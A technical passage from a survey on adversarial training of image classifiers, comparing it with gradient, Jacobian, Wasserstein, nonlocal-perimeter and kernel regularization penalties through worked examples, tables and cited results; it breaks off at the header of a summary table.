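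With an ℓ2 budget, the penalty is close to double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in the early 1990s. They argued that a classifier less sensitive to small input changes should generalize better. The method is named for its two backward passes, one to find the gradient with respect to the input and another to find how that gradient depends on the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compare their result to the equivalence between random input noise and Tikhonov regularization, a classical smoothness penalty.

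Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, generalized double backpropagation into a framework that they named DataGrad. Its objective is the ordinary loss plus λ times any chosen function of the input gradient. The difficulty is that gradient descent needs the derivative of this penalty with respect to the weights, which involves a large matrix of mixed second derivatives. DataGrad avoids computing the matrix:

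1. Backpropagate once, to get the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the input.
2. Find the direction y in which a change to the input gradient would raise the penalty fastest. For an ℓ1 penalty, y is the sign of each slope, which is the FGSM direction.
3. Form a perturbed input x̂ = x + φy, where φ is a small constant.
4. Backpropagate again at x̂, subtract the weight gradient found at x, and divide by φ.

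The result approximates the derivative of the penalty. Adding λ times this result to the ordinary weight gradient gives the full update direction:

$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\Big)\nabla_\theta\ell(x)+\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\hat x)$$

This is also the update for training on a mixture of clean and perturbed examples in which the perturbed share is λ/φ. Setting λ = φ/2 gives the even mixture of Proposition 3, and λ = φ gives FGSM training on perturbed examples alone.

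Ororbia and colleagues conclude that earlier methods of adversarial training were all instances or approximations of gradient regularization. The updates coincide, but step 4 approximates a derivative only when φ is small. They searched values of φ from 0.005 to 0.1, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with a budget of 0.25. At that size, the update is still adversarial training, but it may no longer be closely related to the slope at x. One could equally conclude from the algebra that a gradient penalty computed this way is adversarial training with a small budget.

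Ororbia and colleagues also argue that methods with a fixed budget only approximate their objectives, because they leave out how the worst perturbation shifts as the weights change. This criticism seems mistaken. If the maximizer is exact and the functions are smooth, a small change in the weights can only move the worst perturbation along the edge of the budget. The loss is flat to first order in those directions, so the omitted term is zero, as Danskin's theorem implies.

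DataGrad needs two forward and two backward passes for each weight update. That is about a quarter of the computation required for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, but no less than FGSM training requires.

### Adversaries that move the whole data distribution

A separate line of research, distributionally robust optimization, leads to similar penalties. It trains a model on the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. This is usually the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance of order 1 uses the average distance moved, order 2 the root-mean-square distance, and order ∞ the largest distance.

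Suppose an adversary has 100 training examples and a radius ρ of 0.1. Under order ∞, it may move every example by up to 0.1. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show that this is the adversary used in ordinary adversarial training. Under order 1, it may instead move a single example by 10 and leave the other 99 unchanged.

For the order-1 adversary, the relevant penalty is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, its steepest slope anywhere. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, give the bound

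$$\text{worst-case average loss}\;\le\;\text{average loss}+\rho\,\text{Lip}(\ell)$$

The two sides are equal if the loss is convex in the input and inputs can take any value. For linear predictors with a fixed label, Gao and colleagues prove equality without requiring convexity if the slope of the loss approaches its maximum far from the data. With the hinge or logistic loss, the penalty is exactly ρ‖w‖\*, a norm penalty with a fixed coefficient.

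Adversarial training of the same classifier has no such fixed coefficient. Suppose that moving the whole of an example at margin 2 would lower its margin by 0.7, which raises the logistic loss by 0.114. An order-1 adversary can instead move a tenth of the example's probability ten times as far, which raises the average loss by 0.488. Moving a hundredth of it a hundred times as far raises the loss by 0.679, and the increase approaches 0.7 as the fraction shrinks. The adversary can therefore always reach the steepest part of the loss, whatever the original margin, but only by moving a few inputs arbitrarily far, which is impossible when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

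Equality is harder to obtain for nonlinear models. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, who study regression with neural networks, say that an exact penalty does not exist in general. They do give a condition for equality when the inputs are bounded. Roughly, the loss must rise at its maximum rate all the way from a point with data near it to another point some distance away. (With bounded inputs this can hold only for limited radii, because the adversary eventually runs out of room.)

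Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, obtain equality for some nonconvex losses. They replace the Lipschitz constant with the largest average rate at which the loss rises from a training example to any other point. From every training example, the loss must rise at this rate, or arbitrarily close to it, to some point at least ρ away. They report that equality holds for a clipped loss that stops rising only under certain conditions.

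The clipped network clip(5x, −1, 1), with its examples at −1 and +1, meets the theorem's condition for a radius of 0.7. From x = 1, the hinge loss rises from 0 to 2 over a distance of 1.2, an average rate of 1.67, and no other point gives a higher rate. The other example is symmetrical, so the order-1 adversary adds 0.7 × 1.67 = 1.17 to the average loss. A penalty based on the Lipschitz constant of 5 would add 3.5, and the adversary in ordinary adversarial training adds nothing. An exact theorem about order 1 can therefore be very inaccurate for adversarial training, even with the same network and the same numerical budget.

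For orders above 1, the leading penalty depends on gradients at the data. Gao and colleagues and Kuhn and colleagues give versions of the following expansion for smooth losses:

$$\text{worst-case average loss}=\text{average loss}+\rho\,\Big(\text{average of }\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}+o(\rho)$$

where q = p/(p − 1) for order p, and o(ρ) is an error that shrinks faster than ρ. Order ∞ gives q = 1, so adversarial training penalizes the plain average of the gradient norms, as the calculation for single examples suggests. Lower orders give more weight to steep examples, because the adversary can spend more of its budget on them. If two examples have gradient norms of 1 and 3, the penalty is 2ρ for order ∞ and 2.24ρ for order 2.

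| Order | What the radius limits | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average distance moved | ρ × Lipschitz constant of the loss | An upper bound; exact for linear predictors with hinge or logistic loss, and for some nonlinear losses |
| 2 | Root-mean-square distance moved | ρ × root-mean-square gradient norm | In general, exact only as ρ goes to zero |
| ∞ (adversarial training) | Distance moved by each example | ρ × average gradient norm | In general, exact only as ρ goes to zero |

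Linear regression with squared error is an exception under order 2. Liu and colleagues recount a result that the worst-case loss is exactly (root-mean-square error + ρ‖w‖\*)² if inputs can take any value and the adversary cannot alter the targets. Unlike in adversarial training, the examples share one perturbation budget.

Whether it is reasonable to let ρ go to zero depends on what the adversary is for. Statisticians use these adversaries to guard against the chance features of a finite sample, so they shrink the radius as data accumulate. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recommends a radius roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. In adversarial training, the budget describes what an attacker can do, which does not change when we collect more images. We can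 therefore infer little about a budget of 8/255 from a result about vanishing budgets.

### What curvature does to the approximation

The next term in the expansion measures how the slope changes as the input moves:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\nabla_x\ell(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Doubling a perturbation doubles the gradient term but quadruples the Hessian term. The gradient penalty is too small where the loss curves upward in the direction of the attack, because the loss gets steeper as the perturbation grows, and too large where the loss curves downward.

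As an example of how quickly the error grows, the logistic loss at a margin of 2 rises at a rate of 0.119 per unit of margin lost and has a second derivative of 0.105.

| Reduction in margin | Actual rise in loss | Predicted from slope | Predicted from slope and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0119 | 0.0124 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.119 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 1.186 | 0.358 | 0.830 |

For a reduction in margin of 0.1, the slope term alone estimates the increase in loss to within 5%. For a reduction of 3, it gives less than a third of the actual increase, and adding the curvature term still leaves the estimate much too low. The larger reduction takes the margin from 2 to −1, where the model misclassifies the example and the loss is six times as steep as at the start. The gradient penalty is therefore least accurate for attacks that overturn confident, correct predictions, which are the attacks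 a defense most needs to prevent.

For a linear model with a convex loss such as this one, the gradient penalty never exceeds the loss the adversary adds. This may not hold for a deep network, because its loss is generally not convex in the input. For the clipped network with examples at −0.1 and +0.1, the gradient penalty for a budget of 0.7 is 3.5, but the adversary adds only 1.5 because the output soon levels off.

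Curvature can also change which perturbation is worst. At a point where the gradient is zero, the gradient penalty vanishes, but an ℓ2 adversary can still move in the direction where the loss curves upward most. If the second derivative in that direction is κ, the loss rises by about ½ε²κ. A natural response is to penalize curvature, and gradient and curvature penalties have produced some robustness in experiments.

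Limits on curvature also limit the error. Gao shows that if the gradient changes by at most h per unit of distance, the gradient penalty is wrong by at most hρ² for the order-2 adversary. The bounds of Gao and colleagues imply the same for ordinary adversarial training. Halving the budget ρ halves the penalty and cuts the error bound to a quarter. Kuhn and colleagues give a related upper bound for order 2, the sum of the loss, the gradient penalty and ½hρ², which holds at every radius. This bound can support a defense only if h is known and small.

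Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may dominate for finite perturbations, though the first-order term explained most of the vulnerability in their experiments. For the main comparison, they measured vulnerability with perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the 8/255 limit that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The results are good evidence that the first-order approximation holds for small attacks on those networks, but its error can grow with the square of the perturbation size.

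ReLU networks raise a further problem, because their slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite h exists. Between these jumps, any curvature in the loss comes from the loss function alone, so the Hessian at a training example contains no information about a nearby jump.

### Flat at the data, steep nearby

A shifted version of the clipped network shows how badly the approximation can fail. Keep the examples at x = −1 with label −1 and x = +1 with label +1, and compare

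- g(x) = clip(5x, −1, 1), the original network
- h(x) = clip(5(x − 0.5), −1, 1), which rises from −1 to +1 between x = 0.3 and x = 0.7.

Both networks output −1 and +1 on the two examples, so both have zero hinge loss. Both are also flat there, so their input gradients and second derivatives are zero. Weight decay penalizes them equally, because shifting the function changes only the biases. But an adversary that can move inputs by up to 0.7 can move x = 1 to 0.3, where h outputs −1. This raises h's loss on that example from 0 to 2, while g's loss stays at 0 on both examples. Averaged over the two examples, the adversarial loss is 1 for h and 0 for g.

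For h, the first-order approximation is exact up to a budget of 0.3, because the adversary cannot leave the flat part. At a budget of 0.4, the loss on the vulnerable example is 0.5, and beyond a budget of 0.5 the network misclassifies it. No measurement at x = 1 would reveal this. The theorems remain true because, for each fixed network, the approximation holds when the budget is small enough. But how small the budget must be differs between networks, and training can change the network while the budget stays the same.

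Increasing λ does not help, because the penalty is zero for both g and h. Both functions minimize the penalized objective for every λ, but only g minimizes the adversarial objective with a budget of 0.7. So in this example, no choice of λ gives the two objectives the same set of solutions. Adding penalties on third or higher derivatives at the training examples would not change this, since those derivatives are also zero.

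Attacks that follow the gradient can fail here for the same reason. FGSM starts at x = 1, where the slope is zero, so it does not move. PGD starts at a random point between 0.3 and 1.7, and moves only if that point falls in the sloped region between 0.3 and 0.7, which happens in about 29% of runs. With ten restarts, at least one would land in that region about 97% of the time. A training method has to evaluate the network away from the training inputs to distinguish h from g. PGD with random starts does this, but a penalty on derivatives at the training inputs does not.

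## Exact equivalences for nonlinear models and their conditions

Adversarial training of a nonlinear model can be exactly equivalent to training with a penalty, but each such equivalence restricts the size of the perturbation, how the loss measures its effect, or what the adversary may change. These restrictions determine how much we can infer from the equivalences about ordinary adversarial training.

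### The PGD attack as a power iteration

Inside a linear region, a ReLU network's outputs change by exactly Jδ when the input changes by δ, where J is the Jacobian at that input. The outputs here are the logits, the scores for each class before the network converts them to probabilities. The most an adversary can change them is therefore the budget times an operator norm of J:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q=\epsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q}$$

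The norm p limits the change in the input, and the norm q measures the change in the logits. If both are Euclidean, the operator norm is the spectral norm, which equals the largest singular value of J. (The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions, its singular vectors.)

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, noticed that PGD resembles a standard algorithm for computing this norm, the power method:

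1. Start from a random direction v in input space.
2. Compute u = Jv and rescale it to length 1.
3. Compute Jᵀu, rescale it to length 1, and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component of v along each singular vector by the square of its singular value. If the singular values are 3 and 1 and v starts with equal components along both vectors, their ratio is 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two. So v soon points in the direction that J stretches most.

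PGD uses the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes this by finding u, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and multiplying it by Jᵀ. If the attack maximizes the Euclidean distance between the perturbed and clean logits, u points along f(x+δ) − f(x), which equals Jδ in a linear region. Each PGD step therefore multiplies the current perturbation by J and then by Jᵀ, as the power method does.

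The one remaining difference is that PGD adds the new direction to its current position instead of replacing that position. The larger the step size α, the less the old position matters. In the limit of infinite α, the projection places the attack at x + εv, on the boundary of the allowed perturbations, and the two algorithms take identical steps.

Theorem 1 of Roth and colleagues covers the cases in which p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞. It has three conditions: the whole set of allowed perturbations lies in one linear region, α tends to infinity, and the attack maximizes the ℓq norm of the change in the logits. Training with such an attack then minimizes the average of

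$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q\;=\;\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\epsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}$$

The penalty depends on the data because J differs between linear regions. It does not depend on the label, so one could compute it for an unlabelled image, and it would count as a regularization term under the practical test of Kukačka and colleagues. However, the left-hand side adds a separate term for the change in the logits to the ordinary loss on the clean example, whereas the objective of Mądry and colleagues contains only the loss on the perturbed example.

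### What the conditions exclude

The requirement that the step size be infinite is the mildest. The equation above holds without it, because the equation concerns only the true maximum, but the requirement matters for the algorithms, which may not find that maximum. For some pairs of norms, including an ℓ∞ limit on the input with a Euclidean norm on the logits, computing the operator norm is NP-hard. PGD and the power method can then both miss the maximum, but with an infinite step size they stop at the same point. When Roth and colleagues varied the step size α, robustness rose and then levelled off, staying level even at very large values.

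Requiring a single linear region is much more restrictive. For the shifted network h and its example at x = 1, the theorem covers only budgets below 0.3, the range in which the first-order approximation is also exact. In a large network, the condition fails if even one unit switches on or off within the budget.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2020), but two reviewers raised this objection. One doubted that the condition would hold at a realistic budget such as 8/255, and another pointed out that it would have to hold throughout training.

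In their reply, which NeurIPS also published, Roth and colleagues agreed that the equivalence is exact only for small budgets. They argued that it holds approximately over a much larger range because the Jacobian changes little. Within the budget used for training, about 3% of the units changed state when the input moved in an adversarial direction, and about 1% when it moved in a random one. They called a theorem that allows for such changes "highly non-trivial", because the effect of each change depends on the weights and biases, which other units are on, and the unit's position in the network.

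The measurements satisfied the first reviewer, and they make the approximation plausible for the fully trained networks. But robust training had already made those networks much more linear around the data than ordinary training does. Roth and colleagues report that this happens gradually, so the approximation is probably worse early in training, when the two methods could still move the weights in different directions.

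The reviewers also objected to the attack's loss. Most adversarial training uses cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, and so did the adversarial training and the attacks in Roth and colleagues' own experiments. The choice of loss can change which input an attack moves. For example, a classifier might have two inputs and the logits 10x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − x₂. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the largest change in the logits comes from moving x₁, which raises both by 1. The operator norm mostly measures this change, even though it doesn't affect the difference between the logits, the prediction or the cross-entropy. An attack on the cross-entropy would instead move x₂, which changes the difference by 0.2.

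For two classes, cross-entropy has its own exact formula under the linear-region condition. The loss depends only on the margin m(x), the correct logit minus the other, and m is linear within the region. The worst case is therefore the same as for a linear classifier, with the local gradient in place of the weights:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell=\log\!\Big(1+e^{-\left(m(x)-\epsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_*\right)}\Big)$$

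This contains a gradient norm inside the loss, not an operator norm added to it. Power iteration is also unnecessary, because the worst direction is the same everywhere in the region and a single gradient computation finds it. With more classes, the worst direction depends on which wrong classes are currently most probable, so repeated steps can help.

In their reply, Roth and colleagues noted that earlier defenses had used norms of the change in logits, and that the gradients of cross-entropy and squared error with respect to the logits have the same form, "prediction minus target". A reviewer responded that adversarial logit pairing, a defense they had cited, still generates its examples with the standard loss. The shared gradient form does not make the theorem's loss equivalent to cross-entropy either, because the theorem uses the network's own clean logits as the target, while cross-entropy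 uses the correct label.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Roth and colleagues tested whether the resemblance holds outside these conditions by training a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger wide residual network on CIFAR-10. They compared adversarial training with a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training example, and with a global penalty on the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. They tuned the penalties to roughly match the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network, then attacked every network with ten steps of PGD.

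| Training of the seven-layer network | Clean accuracy | Robustness to ℓ2 PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | Low |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget of 1.75 | 83.6% | Much higher |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm | 84.6% | About the same as adversarial training |
| Penalty on the layers' spectral norms | 81.5% | Little better than ordinary training |

In the wide network, adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty again gave similar clean accuracies (91.8% and 91.3%) and similar robustness. Roth and colleagues also trained networks on weighted mixtures of the two objectives and found that they could continuously substitute one for the other.

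The networks' internal behavior matched too. Both methods greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, which Roth and colleagues measured at the last hidden layer for 200 test images. Both enlarged the linear regions around test images but had no effect on them around random points far from the data, as one would expect of a data-dependent penalty. The adversarial perturbations came from cross-entropy attacks, yet they aligned strongly with the directions that the Jacobian stretched most. Harmless directions like x₁ in the example above therefore do not seem to dominate in these networks.

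The global penalty lowered clean accuracy by 12 percentage points and had almost no effect on the singular values or on robustness. Using ten power iterations per update instead of one made no difference. Roth and colleagues attribute this to the global penalty acting mainly on the sharp changes between classes, much as the clipped network would suggest. Batch normalization, which these networks used, may also have weakened the penalty, because it rescales each layer's outputs and so cancels much of the effect of changing the size of the weights.

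These results are good evidence that the two methods produce similar networks, but weaker evidence that derivatives at the training inputs are enough. Roth and colleagues describe two ways to compute the Jacobian penalty. One uses the singular value itself, and the other, which they found slightly more stable, moves the input a distance ε in the direction of greatest stretch and penalizes the squared change in the logits. Their reported settings for the penalty include a distance of 1.75, so the experiments appear to use the second. In that case, the penalty evaluates the network at the edge of the budget, much as adversarial training does.

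The Jacobian penalty also needs the same forward and backward passes as PGD, and Roth and colleagues describe the two as requiring equal computation. Penalizing the sum of the squared singular values takes less computation, but an ℓ2 adversary's effect on the logits is limited by the largest singular value, not by that sum. For example, singular values of 3, 3 and 3 give a sum of 27, while 5, 0 and 0 give 25, yet the adversary can change the logits by up to 3 per unit of input in the first case and up to 5 in the second.

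Roth and colleagues expected such a penalty to protect less well. They argued similarly against input-gradient penalties and FGSM training, saying that a single backward pass is a poor substitute for several power iterations. Later experiments with gradient penalties cast doubt on this.

### Adversarial risk and the decision boundary

A different equivalence holds for every budget and does not require the model to be linear anywhere. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) obtained it in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* by changing the loss to the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. They study classifiers with two labels, 0 and 1, so each classifier can be described by the region A of input space where it predicts 1.

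The derivation only needs counting. Take an example with label 0.

- If it lies inside A, the classifier gets it wrong already, so the adversary adds nothing.
- If it lies outside A but closer than ε to A, the adversary can push it in, and the loss rises from 0 to 1.
- If it lies farther away, the adversary cannot reach A, and the loss stays at 0.

Examples with label 1 behave the same way with inside and outside exchanged. The average over all examples is therefore

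$$\text{adversarial risk}=\text{standard risk}+P(y=0,\ x\notin A,\ \text{dist}(x,A)<\epsilon)+P(y=1,\ x\in A,\ \text{dist}(x,A^c)<\epsilon)$$

where Aᶜ is everything outside A. The extra terms give the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues write this share as ε times a *nonlocal perimeter*. "Perimeter" fits because, for small ε, the examples near the boundary fill a thin strip whose area is roughly its length times its width. If 10,000 correctly classified examples are spread evenly over a unit square and a straight boundary of length 1 divides them, a budget of 0.01 puts about 200 of them at risk. A boundary twice as long, through equally dense data, would put about 400 at risk. "Nonlocal" means that the perimeter depends on everything within ε of the boundary.

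This penalty differs between the clipped network g and its shifted version h. The boundary of g lies at 0, a distance of 1 from both examples, so with a budget of 0.7 the penalty is zero. The boundary of h lies at 0.5, which is within 0.7 of the example at +1, so the penalty is one half.

The same counting works for ten classes, so the identity can also be used to interpret published robustness figures exactly. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was 41.5 percentage points less accurate under PGD than on clean images, so at least 41.5% of the test images lay on the correct side of the decision boundary but within the perturbation budget of it.

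### Why the perimeter is more than a subtraction

The proof consists of subtracting the standard risk from the adversarial risk, which is possible for any loss. This case is useful because the difference has properties mathematicians already understand from geometry and image processing.

One of these is submodularity. For any two regions A and B,

$$\text{Per}(A\cup B)+\text{Per}(A\cap B)\le\text{Per}(A)+\text{Per}(B)$$

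So if A and B are both optimal under adversarial training, their union and their intersection are optimal too.

Submodularity also leads to a convex problem. Replace the region by a function u that gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and use the loss |u − y|. For an example with label 0, the loss is u itself, and the adversary raises it from u(x) to the highest score within reach. For label 1, the adversary lowers the score to the lowest value within reach. The total increase is ε times a *nonlocal total variation*:

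$$\epsilon\,\text{TV}_\epsilon(u)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}_{y=0}\big(\sup_{B_\epsilon(x)}u-u(x)\big)+\mathbf{1}_{y=1}\big(u(x)-\inf_{B_\epsilon(x)}u\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝟏 is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and B_ε(x) is the set of points the adversary can reach from x.

The coarea formula connects this quantity to the perimeter. If a label-0 example has a score of 0.2 and the adversary can raise it to 0.6, it contributes 0.4. When a threshold turns the scores into yes-or-no predictions, the classifier gets this example right but the adversary can change the answer exactly when the threshold is between 0.2 and 0.6, a range of length 0.4. Adding up the perimeters over all thresholds therefore gives the total variation.

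As a result, the convex relaxation is exact, meaning that every optimal region also solves it and thresholding a solution gives an optimal region. Bungert and colleagues use this to prove that optimal classifiers exist under mild technical conditions. For ℓ2 perturbations, they also show that at least one optimal classifier has a boundary whose direction varies continuously, even if the data are a finite set of points.

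They conclude that the adversary "always enforces regularization of decision boundaries", which slightly overstates the theorem, since adversarial training always permits a smooth boundary but does not always require one. If you remove the parts of an optimal region that are too thin to hold a ball of radius ε, or fill in the gaps that are too thin to hold one, the result is still optimal. So is every region between these two results, however ragged its boundary.

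The perimeter depends on the labels, so it is not a regularization term by the test of Kukačka and colleagues. An ordinary perimeter is the same for a region and its complement, but this one may not be. Reversing every prediction of h would make both examples wrong before any perturbation, and the perimeter term would fall from one half to zero.

There are two larger limitations. First, convexity applies to the function u, but a deep network's scores are not a convex function of its weights, so the theorems on optimal solutions describe a search over all possible classifiers rather than over a network's weights. Second, the interpretation depends on the loss. Under |u − y|, raising the score of a label-0 example from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.2 to the loss, the same as raising it from 0.5 to 0.7. Under cross-entropy, these changes add 0.25 and 0.51, so the increase depends on the starting score as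 well as on how much the score varies nearby. Even for regression with absolute error, where a similar decomposition exists, Bungert and colleagues say the meaning of the associated perimeter is not obvious.

### Ties between worst perturbations

The convex problem still contains a maximum over nearby points, which complicates optimization. Suppose a label-0 example has a score of 0.2, and the highest score the adversary can reach is 0.4, at two points on opposite sides of the example. Lowering the score at only one of them does not reduce the adversarial loss, because the adversary can use the other. The loss then has no ordinary derivative, and Danskin's theorem no longer justifies training on a single worst point. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, consider the assumption of a unique worst point too strong for most real situations.

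They solve this by letting the adversary choose a probability distribution over nearby points instead of a single point. This doesn't make the adversary stronger, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. But for a fixed choice of distributions, which they call a random walk, the penalty is now linear in u. The total variation is the maximum of this penalty over all permitted random walks. When several points tie for the maximum, any mixture of them gives a valid subgradient, which replaces the derivative where the function has a kink.

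For continuous scores that tend to zero at infinity, Bungert and Schmitt prove that a best random walk always exists, and they describe all the subgradients. For a wider class of bounded, possibly discontinuous scores, random walks can usually only approach the best value, and Bungert and Schmitt have no explicit description of the subgradients.

Image-denoising algorithms with convergence guarantees rely on a similar formula for ordinary total variation. They alternate between improving the image and improving the dual variable, which would be the random walk in adversarial training. Bungert and Schmitt present their result as a first step towards treating adversarial training this way. The result strengthens the case that the penalty is a genuine mathematical object, but a practical method for deep networks would still have to handle the nonconvex dependence on the weights.

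### Two-layer networks with vanishing budgets

As the budget shrinks, the nonlocal total variation also has a limit, which Bungert and Schmitt describe as an ordinary total variation weighted by the density of the data. Bungert and Stinson's *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) studies this limit through Gamma-convergence, a notion of convergence for objectives under which, given some compactness, minimizers converge to minimizers. The result concerns all possible classifiers and unlimited data.

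Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended it to actual networks trained on finite samples. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and classify inputs into two classes. The objective is

$$\hat R_n(f_\theta)+\epsilon_n\,\widehat{\text{TV}}_{\epsilon_n}(f_\theta)+\lambda_n\cdot\tfrac12\sum_i\big(a_i^2+\|w_i\|_2^2\big)$$

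The three parts are the average loss on n training examples, the nonlocal total variation on the same examples, and weight decay on each hidden unit's outgoing weight aᵢ and incoming weights wᵢ.

The number of examples n and the number of hidden units m go to infinity together, while the budget ε and the weight-decay coefficient λ go to zero. The budget must shrink slowly enough that ε√n grows faster than (log n)^{3/2} and ε√m grows without limit. The ratio λ/ε must approach a positive, finite constant α. One permitted schedule sets m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million.

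Under these conditions, and with some regularity of the loss and the data, a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function f with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such functions in the class, the limit minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_*+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The first term is the average gradient norm over the data. The second, the *Barron semi-norm*, is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any two-layer network that represents f, allowing any width, even infinite. For a linear function w·x, the semi-norm equals ‖w‖₂, so with an ℓ∞ adversary the total penalty is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂.

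The result therefore contains both a data-dependent penalty, the gradient norm, which comes from the adversarial term, and a parameter penalty, the Barron semi-norm, which comes from the weight decay that Lunk and colleagues added to keep the weights from growing without limit. Their proof does not cover the case α = 0, in which weight decay becomes negligible compared with the adversary.

In the limit, the penalty only breaks ties between functions that already have the lowest expected loss. That differs from adversarial training at a fixed budget, which gives up clean accuracy for robustness. The limit may also be a long way off. With the schedule above, (log n)^{3/2}/(ε√n), which must go to zero, is still about 5 at a million examples and falls below 1 only beyond twenty trillion. (The theorem specifies no constants, so these values are only a rough indication.)

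The theorem's objective also differs from that of adversarial training, and Lunk and colleagues call the two "loosely equivalent". They are strictly equivalent for the absolute loss that Bungert and colleagues used, but the theorem also allows cross-entropy, for which they can differ a lot. Take a label-0 example with a logit of −4 that the adversary can raise to −3.3. The cross-entropy rises by only 0.018, so adversarial training barely penalizes the change, while the total variation term adds the full 0.7. Like an ordinary norm penalty on a linear model, this term does not fade as the model becomes confident. Lunk and colleagues expect that a similar theorem for the original objective would give a penalty on the gradient of the loss, as the first-order expansion does, but they have not proved it.

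Their experiments suggest that the gap may matter little in practice. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the total variation objective behaved much like adversarially trained ones and had slightly higher robust accuracy.

They also tested a prediction about norms in deep networks, which the theorem does not cover. An ℓ∞ adversary should penalize gradients the way the Lasso penalizes weights, setting many components to zero. This would explain why adversarially trained networks have mostly blank saliency maps, which are images showing the pixels that most affect the output. In residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradients fell and their sparsity rose as the ℓ∞ training budget grew. Neither weight decay nor ℓ2 adversarial training raised a standard measure of sparsity. This dependence on the adversary's norm is the most persuasive evidence, because a general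 smoothing effect would not explain it.

### Kernel models and perturbed features

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, obtain an exact formula by changing what the adversary may alter. A kernel model maps each input to a vector of features φ(x), possibly infinitely many, and then applies a linear function: f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. The prediction can be highly nonlinear in x but is linear in the features. If the adversary perturbs the features directly, by a vector d of length at most δ, the calculation for linear regression carries over:

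$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}\big(y-\langle f,\phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\big)^2$$

Here ‖f‖ is the length of f as a vector in feature space, and kernel ridge regression penalizes its square. The resulting problem is convex, and solving it requires no attack algorithm.

As in linear regression, this objective is not the squared error plus a fixed penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues minimize it by solving a sequence of kernel ridge regressions. In each round, an example with error |r| gets the weight 1 + δ‖f‖/|r|, and the coefficient of ‖f‖² is the average of δ² + δ|r|/‖f‖ over the examples. With δ‖f‖ = 0.7, an example with an error of 2 gets a weight of 1.35, and one with an error of 0.1 gets a weight of 8.

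On clean data, as with linear models, a good budget δ does not depend on how noisy the outputs are. Ribeiro and colleagues prove error bounds for a δ that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In their experiments, this δ often did about as well as kernel ridge regression with a penalty chosen by testing many values on held-out data (cross-validation).

The formula allows for any feature change of size up to δ, which includes every input change that moves φ(x) by at most δ, so it gives an upper bound on the loss under those input changes. For a Gaussian kernel e^(−γ‖x−x′‖²), inputs a distance r apart have features a distance √(2 − 2e^(−γr²)) apart. With γ = 1, protecting against input changes of 0.1 requires δ = 0.141.

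However, the feature adversary can reach points in feature space that correspond to no input. If f fits an example exactly and is constant around it, an adversary limited to small input changes cannot increase the loss, while the feature adversary still adds δ²‖f‖² to it. Since ‖f‖ does not depend on where the data lie, it has the same weakness as the weight penalties for the clipped network. For the Gaussian kernel, distances in feature space never exceed √2, so a feature adversary with a budget above √2 is at least as powerful as one that can replace the input with any other input.

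The same algebra would apply to the last layer of a deep network if an adversary perturbed that layer's inputs. The result would penalize the last layer's weights but not account for how earlier layers turn small image changes into large feature changes, which is much of the difficulty.

### The results compared

The table uses the four strengths of claim introduced earlier. Some of the results fit none of them exactly.

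| Result | Model | Loss | Condition | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
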